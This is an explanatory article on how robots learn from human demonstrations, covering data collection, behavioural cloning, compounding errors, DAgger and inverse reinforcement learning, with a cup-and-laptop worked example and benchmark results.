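# Learning from human demonstrations in robotics, and inferring what the demonstrator wants

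## What a demonstration is and what a robot can learn from it

Learning from demonstration means teaching a robot a task by showing it the task. A person, called the demonstrator, does something such as folding a towel or pouring a glass of water, either with their own hands or by moving the robot. The recording of this is a demonstration. The demonstrator may be an expert or someone who has never touched a robot before. A learning algorithm then turns a collection of demonstrations into behaviour, either by copying what the demonstrator did or by inferring what they were trying to achieve. The choice between these hardly matters when the demonstrator is skilled and the robot works in the conditions of the recording, but it can matter a great deal otherwise.

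Engineers use demonstrations partly because the alternatives are difficult. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), points out that programming the right action for every situation is laborious and sometimes intractable. An engineer can instead give the robot a numerical score to maximise and let it practise. But a good score is hard to write down, a robot can maximise a careless one in ways nobody wanted, and real-world practice can be expensive or dangerous.

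Robot data is also scarce. The models behind chatbots learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. No comparable public stock of robot data exists, as Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot*. Any passage of text also supplies its own training examples, because a model can be trained to predict each next word. A web video of someone folding a shirt contains no motor commands for a robot arm to predict, so people have to make the data.

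### How people make demonstrations

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, orders the methods by how close the recording is to something a robot could execute. Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control, is the closest. The controls may be a joystick, a virtual-reality handset whose motion the arm follows, or a second "leader" arm that the person moves and the working arm mirrors. At each moment, a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and its next movement. In training, Potter explains, the model predicts the movement from the images and the robot's state, and the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the error. The robot can make the recorded movements because it made them during the demonstration. The main drawback is cost, because every hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. The person also often cannot feel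 what the gripper is touching, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

A person can also guide the arm through the task by hand, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. This restores the sense of touch. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), another survey, classes it as teleoperation, but kinesthetic teaching records where the arm was without recording the commands that would send it there. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, recovered the commands by having the robot replay each recording. At each step, they used the difference between the arm's current position and the next demonstrated position as the action. The replay also gave them camera images with no human hand in the way.

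This worked for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It failed at first on a pump bottle of hand sanitiser, because a log of positions does not record how hard the person pressed. Most of the twelve students in the study preferred hand guidance for controlling the robot, but most would choose teleoperation for collecting data in bulk, because moving the arm by hand is tiring and each replay takes time. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, saw a similar pattern in a trial with only eight people. Hand guidance gave the shortest demonstrations and the lowest workload, although a joystick did best at simple peg picking.

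With a handheld gripper, a person can record demonstrations without a robot. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, introduced a portable gripper with a camera on it, so that a person could do the task anywhere using a robot's hand instead of their own. According to *YUBI* (2026), a later design for precise two-handed work, the attraction is that the recorded positions and images fit the robot without anyone having to operate one. For NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), Diaa Hadid visited Objectways, a company that records this way in the southern Indian city of Karur. Young men there with cameras strapped to their heads use claw-like grippers to screw bottle lids off and on. They work through dozens of bottles of different shapes and materials, and repeat the exercise about 100 times.

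Video of people at work is the kind of demonstration furthest from the robot. In a textile factory in the same city, Hadid met Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons for $90 a month and was wearing a head-mounted camera for the third time. She learned from Hadid that the footage was for training robots. Kirubakaran is a demonstrator in the sense used here, though she never set out to demonstrate anything. Such recording is growing fast. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a garment factory that pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear cameras. The article also reports that the retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of video within two years with the help of up to 600,000 people. *EgoLive* (2026), which presents a large dataset of this kind, argues that wearable cameras are cheap and portable, and that a bare hand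 can do things a claw cannot.

The video lacks nearly everything specific to a robot. *Physical AI* lists the missing data as joint positions, gripper signals, touch measurements and any feedback from a robot carrying out the movement. An Objectways employee told NPR that many Indian households eat from stainless steel plates and many American ones from ceramic, which a robot will smash if it grips as hard as it safely could grip steel. Clients in the United States therefore pay for footage of Americans doing housework. But video shows only the type of plate, so data on finger pressure has to come from another source.

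Video has nonetheless proved more useful than these gaps would suggest. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports that its HumanEgo system achieved an average success rate of 92.5% on four real tasks with 30 minutes of human demonstrations per task, and outperformed training on teleoperation data collected over the same amount of time by 41%. 易 reports that Nvidia used more than 400,000 hours of first-person human video for its GR00T 2 robot model, and that average progress across 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

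### States, actions and rewards

Before an algorithm can learn from a recording, someone has to put the recording in a standard form. This is usually a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making decisions one after another. A robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it can illustrate the model's parts.

The state describes the situation at one moment, completely enough that earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what happens next. *Masked IRL* (2025), a study of robots that learn from demonstrations and spoken-style instructions, represents the state of almost exactly this scene as a list of 19 numbers. Twelve give the position and orientation of the robot's hand, three the position of a person standing nearby, three the position of the laptop, and one the height of the table. This choice of state leaves out how full the cup is, so a robot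 that uses it cannot learn to take more care with a full cup than with an empty one.

An action is what the robot does in a state, such as moving its hand slightly to the left or opening its gripper. The world then changes to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This is called the Markov property. For example, if the arm moves left, the cup will very probably end up a little further left, but there is a small chance that it will slip.

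A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. "Move straight towards the far end of the table, and stop if the person steps closer" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns camera images into joint movements. A robot following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish: cup here, move left, cup there, move left again, and so on until the cup is down.

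The reward function R(s, a) represents the objective by giving a score to taking action a in state s. For the cup, it might subtract a little for every moment of travel, more for every moment the cup is above the laptop, and a lot for a spill. The size of the laptop penalty depends on the laptop's owner.

To judge a whole trajectory one adds up its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

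R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 received ten steps from now counts as about 3.5. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at 1 the timing makes no difference. Values below 1 also keep the sum of discounted rewards finite for a robot that never stops working, provided the rewards are bounded. A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher expected sum from any state. The Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the reward function and the discount factor.

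A demonstration is a trajectory, or the part of one that the equipment recorded. It contains states and, if the demonstrator used a robot or a robot's gripper, something close to actions. It contains no rewards, because nobody recorded a score during the task.

### Copying the actions or inferring the objective

An algorithm can learn from demonstrations that have no scores. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action in each state, without modelling why the demonstrator chose it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the actions as evidence about the reward function, then finds a policy that does well under the inferred reward. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two using a car that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a certain junction, but may fail at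 a junction the expert never visited. If the algorithm instead infers that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, the car can plan a good route through streets that aren't in any demonstration.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when somebody tidies a room. Suppose that in every demonstration the laptop lay on the straight line between the cup's starting point and its destination, and the person always steered around it to the left. Someone then moves the laptop to the left side of the table, clearing the straight line. A robot that has learned only the movements will still swing left and carry the coffee over the laptop, whereas a robot with a reward function that penalises passing over laptops will plan a new, straight route.

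This slightly overstates the advantage of IRL. If the demonstrations had covered many laptop positions, a cloned policy could well have learned that the detour depends on where the laptop is. And if the laptop was always in one spot, the detour fits a preference for the left side of the table as well as it fits a wish to protect the laptop. A robot that learns a reward for keeping left will carry the coffee over the moved laptop, just as it would if it copied the movements. IRL also requires more from the engineer, who has to supply some idea of what might matter to the person, a way for the robot to plan, and an assumption about how people's objectives affect their behaviour. When those are right, the gain is considerable, because an objective can carry over to a new room and even to a robot with a different body, for which the demonstrator's own movements might be unsuitable or impossible.

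### The cup and the laptop

A person steers a robot's gripper, which holds a cup, from one end of a table to the other. A laptop sits in the middle, so the person can take a short route over it or a longer one around it. Researchers have used versions of this scene for years. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) includes a task in which a simulated person wants the arm to avoid passing above a laptop. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot carries a fragile coffee cup, which could slip, above a table with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on it. In the first scene, what can the robot learn from the person's choice of route about how much the laptop matters to them?

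Suppose they go around the laptop. The detour takes extra time but keeps the coffee away from the laptop, so it seems fair to conclude that the laptop's safety is worth at least that much time to them. This sets a minimum but no maximum, since someone who would only mildly regret a spill might take the same detour as someone whose laptop holds the only copy of their thesis. Finding a maximum would require seeing the person refuse a detour because it was too long. Even the minimum assumes that they took the detour to protect the laptop, when they may have been keeping the cup away from a colleague or may have found that direction easier to steer.

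If they instead go over the laptop, the same reasoning implies that the time saved mattered more to them than the risk. But *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a demonstrator who cares about the laptop and fails to keep a safe distance from it because it is difficult to hold a cup level, avoid collisions and mind every object on the table at once. The robot cannot distinguish this person from an indifferent one using the demonstrations alone. According to the paper, current methods implicitly assume indifference, giving the distance to the laptop little weight if it varies from one demonstration to the next. A person who was worried about the laptop but struggled with the joystick could then end up with a robot that carries coffee over the laptop.

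## Copying the demonstrator's actions

Behavioural cloning turns the recording of a person carrying the cup past the laptop into a long list of pairs. Each pair contains an observation, which is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors registered at one instant, and the action the person took next. The policy learns to predict the action from the observation.

### From recordings to a policy

Gammelli and colleagues break the method into four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a type of model for the policy, choose a loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are), and adjust the model's parameters to make the loss small.

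Copying a demonstrator's actions first requires deciding what counts as an action. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced the widely used ACT policy, a person moves two leader arms and two follower arms copy them. The observation consists of the followers' joint positions and images from four cameras, but the action is the leaders' joint positions. When a gripper presses on something, the follower lags behind the leader, and a low-level controller turns the gap into force. The recorded actions therefore keep the information about force that hand guidance lost in the pump bottle example.

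A short recording yields many training pairs. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), a demonstration lasts 17 seconds on average, which gives 514 pairs at 30 frames a second. Two hundred demonstrations give about 100,000 pairs.

For continuous actions such as joint angles, the simplest loss is the squared error. If f(o) is the action the policy predicts from observation o, and a is what the demonstrator did, training minimises the average of

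‖f(o) − a‖²

over all the pairs. For discrete actions, such as which button to press, one can count wrong predictions or use the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrated action. Once trained, the policy receives the robot's current observation, the robot carries out the predicted action, and the cycle repeats. During training every observation came from the demonstrator's recording. Now each one depends on what the policy itself just did, and this is where most of the trouble starts.

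### Action chunks and the problem of averaging

Most current robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, instead of a single action. In Cowling's trial, ACT predicted 100 actions at a time, or about 3.3 seconds of movement, and carried them all out before using a new observation. Other systems discard the end of each chunk. The BMW robot described below, for example, predicts 20 actions and executes the first 8.

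Many methods also try to represent several valid ways of doing a task. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass the laptop on the left and half on the right. If a move to the left is +1, a move to the right is −1, and the policy outputs f, then the average squared error is ½(f − 1)² + ½(f + 1)² = f² + 1. This is smallest at f = 0, so the policy that minimizes the error goes straight over the laptop, which no demonstrator did.

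A flow policy is meant to avoid this. In training, the algorithm mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise z to get ta + (1 − t)z, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and the observation, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy starts with fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in several small steps. Different noise samples may lead to different actions, such as moving left or moving right. Diffusion policies similarly turn noise into actions by gradually removing the noise.

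Vision-language-action models add a network pretrained on images and text, so that a robot can take instructions in words. A prominent example is π0.5 (Physical Intelligence, 2025). It joins a vision-language model to a smaller "action expert" that generates chunks of actions by flow matching, and it is pretrained on data from many robots. The version Cowling used has 4.1 billion parameters.

In practice these policies may not keep both routes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion policies to rotate a T-shaped block by half a turn, which works equally well clockwise and anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so both directions were equally common in the data. But on average, each policy made 97.6% of its attempts in one direction, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The preferred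 direction varied between training runs. Such a policy avoids the middle, but it has no second route if something blocks the first.

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) doubt that multiple routes explain the success of these policies at all. Across 28 benchmarks, ordinary squared-error policies did about as well as flow policies when given the same network designs, except on a few tasks that need high precision. The researchers also had flow policies execute the average of 64 sampled actions. On a delicate task of hanging up a tool, success fell only from 80% to 76%, though averaging two opposite routes should have caused far more failures. They attribute flow's advantage to building up the action in several supervised steps with some noise in training, and their simple two-step policy did about as well as flow. Averaging is a real problem in the cup example,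 but it is probably not the main reason engineers get better results with flow and diffusion.

### How small errors compound

A cloned policy is never perfect, so the arm may drift slightly towards the laptop. If the demonstrator never let the cup get that close, the policy has no examples of how to steer back. Its next action is then likely to be worse, and the cup may end up even further from the demonstrated positions.

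To see how much this can cost, let a task last T steps, and let a step cost 0 if it goes well and at most 1 if it goes badly. In situations the demonstrator visited, the policy errs with probability ε. Until its first mistake, the policy is in such a situation, so the chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε. After that, training guarantees nothing, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. A first mistake on step 1 costs T, on step 2 it costs T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is therefore at most

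εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2.

If the errors cluster near the beginning rather than spreading evenly, the loss can approach εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) start from this bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

If each mistake spoiled only one step, a policy that makes one mistake in a thousand steps would lose an average of 0.1 steps in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. In the worst case, a mistake spoils every remaining step, and the average losses are about 5 and 20 steps if errors are evenly spread. Cowling's average demonstration has 514 steps, for which the worst-case loss is about 132 steps, or a quarter of the task.

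More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game where the track floats in space. With ordinary cloning, the kart kept falling off however many laps the human expert added, because the laps were all alike and contained hardly any recoveries. They found the same problem in a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had not learned what to do when Mario was already pressed up against one.

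### Asking what the demonstrator would have done

Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), begins with ordinary cloning. The robot then runs the learned policy, mistakes included, and the demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these pairs to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

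Ignoring a constant, the policy is guaranteed to lose at most uTε more than the demonstrator. Here ε is the error rate in the states the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss grows at most in proportion to T because a mistake no longer takes the policy outside the states it has trained on, so each step adds at most uε. With ε = 0.001, T = 200 and u = 3, the bound is 0.6 steps instead of 20.

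The guarantee is only useful when u is small, as it is when the robot can recover from an error by steering a drifting cup back on course. If one error can ruin the rest of the task, such as spilling coffee into a keyboard, then u is about T and the bound again grows with the square of T. The new ε may also be larger than the old one, since the policy has to imitate the demonstrator in a wider range of states. Labelling is awkward for people too, because they have to say what they would do at each moment while the robot does something else. Letting them take over the controls when the robot goes astray is often easier.

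### When the bound is too gloomy, and when it is too hopeful

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning, trained with the log loss, can do much better than εT² suggests. They assumed that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, that the learner's candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, and that one policy serves for every step. Under these conditions, the chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in a run shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and does not depend on the run's length. A departure adds at most T to the loss, so the expected loss grows with T rather than T². DAgger then has no guaranteed advantage without further assumptions. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between the learned policy and the demonstrator did not widen with longer runs.

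The second assumption is hard for a robot to satisfy. A demonstrator screwing on a lid can feel when it catches the thread, but the cameras do not record this, so no policy based on the images alone can match the demonstrator exactly.

Continuous actions create a different difficulty, because a policy that could match a button press exactly will always miss a joint angle by some small amount. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if disturbances to the system die out on their own and the demonstrator is smooth and consistent. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, one millimetre would become 13 centimetres after 100 steps. Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations, where the corrections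 that stabilise one destabilise the other. This is a worst case, and errors will grow more slowly on most robots. But the result applies to any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone, including one obtained by inverse reinforcement learning without further practice.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, showed that long enough action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance. A robot arm whose low-level controller tracks position commands is roughly such a system. In the middle of a chunk, the policy does not react to its own deviations, so it cannot amplify them, and the controller has time to damp them. For systems that do not settle by themselves, the researchers recommend adding small random disturbances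 to the actions during some of the demonstrations. The recordings then include the demonstrator's recoveries, so nobody has to label the robot's mistakes later.

### How many demonstrations a robot needs

Cowling tested four policies on an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The robot had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, had prior training on other robot data. The table gives the success rates, most of them based on 40 attempts.

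| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 25 | 28% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 45% | 68% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% | 35% | 20% |
| 200 | 88% | 73% | 38% | 40% |

Prior training gave π0.5 a large lead with 12 or 25 demonstrations and no measurable lead with 100. The flattening at the bottom of the table is harder to interpret because Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed. A policy with 200 demonstrations therefore saw each frame about 17 times less often than one with 12, and some policies may have needed longer training. Differences under about 25 percentage points could also be due to chance. The way π0.5 was adapted to the task mattered more than the amount of data. Retraining its whole action expert, as in the table, succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts, while adjusting 0.07% of the model's parameters succeeded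 in 4 of 110.

*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that BMW and the Swiss start-up mimic robotics ran with car parts. Their policy, FLUX-mimic, builds on a model trained to predict video and learns to predict both the coming frames and the robot's actions. One task was to pick soft foam covers out of a bin and place them in slots. After one hour of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 45% of 40 attempts, against 7.5% for a flow policy trained only on this task and 2.5% for π0.5. FLUX-mimic reached 77.5% after two hours and 95% after eight. With all 32 hours, FLUX-mimic scored 92.5%, the flow policy 70% and π0.5 82.5%.

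FLUX-mimic had learned from more than the two hours. Its video model had trained on millions of hours of general footage and all 296 hours of the project's industrial recordings, which included this task. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) notes that how much practice an entirely new job needs is still unknown. Predicting video did seem to help, because success on the foam covers fell from 20 out of 20 to 13 out of 20 without it.

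With little data, π0.5 did best in Cowling's trial but worst in this one. Chisari and colleagues suspect the robot's hands caused the poor result, because Physical Intelligence had trained π0.5 mainly on two-finger grippers and the foam task used hands with fingers. On a second robot with grippers, π0.5 and FLUX-mimic both averaged 60% over two tasks. Prior training seems to reduce the number of demonstrations needed mostly when it resembles the new task.

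### Purposes and slips

With two of Cowling's policies, the arm often never moved. At least for Diffusion Policy, the cause was a pause at the start of the demonstrations. The operator usually waited before moving, typically for 2.8 seconds, and the policy learned to stay in the starting position. It failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pause from the same demonstrations and retrained the policy, it failed to start in 15 of 150. ACT and π0.5 always started, even though they learned from the uncut recordings. ACT's longer chunks may have helped because they usually extended past the pause, but π0.5 had short chunks, and Cowling could not explain why it always started.

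The policy that froze had done what its training rewarded. The loss measures the distance between predicted and demonstrated actions, and a second of waiting counts as much as a second of reaching for the ball. If a slip occurs in one recording out of 200, the others will mostly outweigh it. But the policy will learn a habit that appears in most of the recordings, whether it is a pause or a detour that the person took only because the joystick was awkward. With more data from the same person, the policy copies the habit more accurately.

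Cowling could remove the pause because he knew that waiting was not part of putting a ball in a basket. The recordings did not contain that knowledge, and behavioural cloning cannot infer it.

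## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour sensible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the costs that a controller is minimising.

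Most IRL algorithms run the same loop, which Gammelli and colleagues describe in general form. The algorithm adjusts the reward function to explain the demonstrations better, finds a policy that does well under the new reward function, and repeats until neither changes much. Finding the policy is an ordinary planning or reinforcement learning problem, but the algorithm may have to solve it many times, using a model of the environment, a simulator or a real robot. IRL therefore takes much more computation or robot time than cloning.

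In the cup example, let the short route over the laptop be 3 units long and the long route around it be 6. Each unit of travel reduces the reward by 1, and passing over the laptop reduces it by an unknown amount w. The trip is short enough to ignore discounting, so γ is 1. The short route then has a total reward of −3 − w and the long route a total of −6, which makes the long route better by w − 3. The robot has to work out w from the person's choices.

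### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally and asked which reward functions would make that true. In their simplest case the algorithm receives the demonstrator's whole policy, the probabilities of moving between states, and the discount factor. The reward function R is a list with one number for each state. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

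(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state, the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from there by following the policy. P_π contains the probabilities of the next state if the demonstrator follows the policy, and P_a contains those probabilities if they take action a instead. The inequality therefore requires that a single departure from the policy never leads to states with higher value on average, which also ensures that no series of departures helps.

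Each inequality is linear in R, so linear programming can search the reward functions that satisfy all of them. If the person always takes the long route, the cup example has one inequality, w − 3 ≥ 0.

Every w from 3 upwards fits the demonstration, but the algorithm has to return one. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the demonstrated actions from the alternatives. Their rule sums the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one over all states, subtracts λ times the size of the rewards, and maximises the result within fixed bounds. In the cup example, the gap is w − 3 and the penalty is λw, so the rule maximises (1 − λ)w − 3. The engineer's choice of λ and the bounds therefore determines the answer, which is the largest permitted w if λ is below 1 and 3 if λ is above 1.

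Ng and Russell also gave a version for rewards built from features and another for when the algorithm has only recorded trajectories to learn from. But the assumption of optimality fits poorly with a person who goes around the laptop 88 times in 100 and over it 12 times. An optimal demonstrator would mix the routes only if they were equally good, which would require w to be exactly 3.

### Matching feature counts

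Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get good behaviour without identifying the right reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. The expected total reward of any policy is then θ · μ, where μ is the list of expected feature totals. In the cup example, the two features are the distance travelled and the number of times the cup passes over the laptop. For the person who takes the long route 88% of the time, the average distance is 0.88 × 6 + 0.12 × 3 = 5.64 units, and the average number of crossings is 0.12.

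Suppose the robot finds a policy whose feature totals lie within a distance ε of the person's. If the weights have length at most 1, then

|θ · μ_robot − θ · μ_person| ≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖μ_robot − μ_person‖ ≤ ε.

So the robot's total reward is within ε of the person's, whatever the person's weights are.

The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε.

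If the first policy is the short route, it travels 3 units and makes one crossing. On average, the person travels 2.64 units further and makes 0.88 fewer crossings. The weights that give the largest margin are proportional to these differences, about +0.95 for distance and −0.32 for a crossing. The best policy for these weights is the long route. The person's totals are now a weighted average of the two routes' totals, so no weights make the person better than both, and the algorithm stops. A robot that takes the long route 88% of the time and goes over the laptop 12% of the time matches the person exactly.

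The weights that led to this policy reward the robot for travelling further, although the person dislikes travelling. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but its policy will score close to the expert on that function. The method returns a policy to use in the same environment, and the weights are a by-product that nobody should reuse in a different one. The policy also matches the person's 12 trips over the laptop, because the method does not treat them as mistakes.

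### The Boltzmann model

To treat some choices as mistakes, the robot needs a model of how often people make them. The usual one is noisy rationality, or the Boltzmann model. Someone choosing between several options picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(β × value of i) / (sum over all options j of exp(β × value of j)).

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. With two options, the log-odds of choosing the better one equal β times the difference in value. The model therefore predicts that people choose almost at random between options of similar value and very rarely pick a much worse option.

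Suppose the person steering the cup is rested and β is 1. They take the long route 88 times in 100, so the odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. The long route is better by w − 3, so w − 3 is about 2 and w is about 5. Passing over the laptop is therefore about as bad for this person as five extra units of travel.

The person's errors made this estimate possible. If the person had taken the long route every time, the best-fitting w would have been infinite, because a larger w always makes an unbroken run of long routes more likely. With 12 errors, we can estimate how strongly the person prefers the long route, provided the model correctly describes how people make errors. Even then, the estimate is fairly rough, because 100 choices leave a margin of about 0.6 on either side of 5. It also depends on β, which has to be lower for a tired person who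 makes more mistakes.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the model to compute a probability for every candidate reward function. Their method starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward function R was before the demonstrations D, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

The Boltzmann model gives P(D | R) one demonstrated action at a time. The value of an action, usually written Q*(s, a), is the total reward the person could expect by taking it and acting optimally from then on.

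For example, suppose w is 1, 5 or 9, with equal prior probabilities. With β = 1, the person would take the long route 12%, 88% or 99.8% of the time respectively. After one demonstration of the long route, the probabilities of the three values are 6%, 44% and 50%. The robot has good evidence against w = 1 but almost none to separate 5 from 9. After all 100 demonstrations, almost all the probability is on 5. A method that returned a single best guess after the first demonstration would choose 9 without showing that 5 was nearly as likely.

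Real problems have far too many possible reward functions to list. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, makes small random changes to a reward function and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, it visits reward functions in proportion to their probability. But every change requires planning again to find Q*. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a sampler, ValueWalk, that randomly changes the Q-values instead and computes the reward from them, which takes much less computation than finding Q-values from a reward.

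### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to feature matching with a different complaint. When a demonstrator is imperfect, many mixtures of policies have the right feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng had given no reason to prefer one. Ziebart and colleagues chose the probability distribution over whole trajectories that matches the totals and otherwise has the highest possible entropy, so that it expresses no preference the features do not require. The distribution turns out to have the form

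P(trajectory) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

where f is the list of the trajectory's feature totals and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann model with whole trajectories as the options. The formula has no separate β because the size of the weights absorbs it. If the reward has fixed units, as it does in the cup example, the probability is proportional to exp(β × reward).

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The logarithm of one trajectory's probability is θ · f − log Z. As θ changes, the first term changes at the rate f, and log Z changes at the rate of the average feature totals that the model predicts. The gradient of the average log-probability is therefore

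observed feature counts − predicted feature counts.

In the cup example, the only unknown is w, the penalty for passing over the laptop. With w = 0, the model predicts that the person will pass over the laptop on 95% of trips, but they did so on only 12%, so the algorithm raises w. At w = 3 it predicts 50%, still too high. At w = 5 it predicts 12%, the gradient is about zero, and the search ends at the same answer as the calculation with odds. If the outcome of every action is certain, the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one. Because the feature counts match at the end, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies.

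A large environment has too many trajectories for a computer to list. The algorithm works backwards from the goal, adding up the exponentiated rewards of every way to continue from each state. These sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then computes the expected number of visits to each state, which is enough to calculate the predicted counts.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on taxis in Pittsburgh. They recorded 25 drivers for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and represented the road network as over 300,000 states. The 22 features counted things like miles of motorway and hard left turns. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each remaining trip from only its start and destination. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and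 77.3% for a version of the Boltzmann model that works one action at a time. The advantage over the action-by-action model was statistically significant but small.

Those two models agree when there is only one choice to make, as with the cup, but they can differ over a series of choices because they count alternatives differently. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, one of which branches off at the first junction while the other two share a road and separate later. A model of whole trajectories gives each route a probability of one third. An action-by-action model splits the first junction evenly, giving the separate route 50% and the others 25% each. The action-by-action probabilities change on the return journey, because the same junctions come in a different order.

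Inference is harder when a trajectory depends partly on chance, for example because the cup can slip. The 2008 method handles this with an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart later developed maximum causal entropy IRL for such cases. It models a person who maximises expected reward plus a bonus, with weight 1/β, for keeping their choices random.

### Adversarial versions

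Newer methods replace hand-made features with neural networks. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, one network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's states and actions from the robot's. The robot practises using a second network, its policy, and earns reward whenever the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. The two networks train in turns until the discriminator can do no better than guessing. GAIL can imitate complicated movements from few demonstrations, but it returns only a policy. An ideal discriminator ends up giving the same score to every action the demonstrator or the robot might take, so it is useless as a reward function for anything else.

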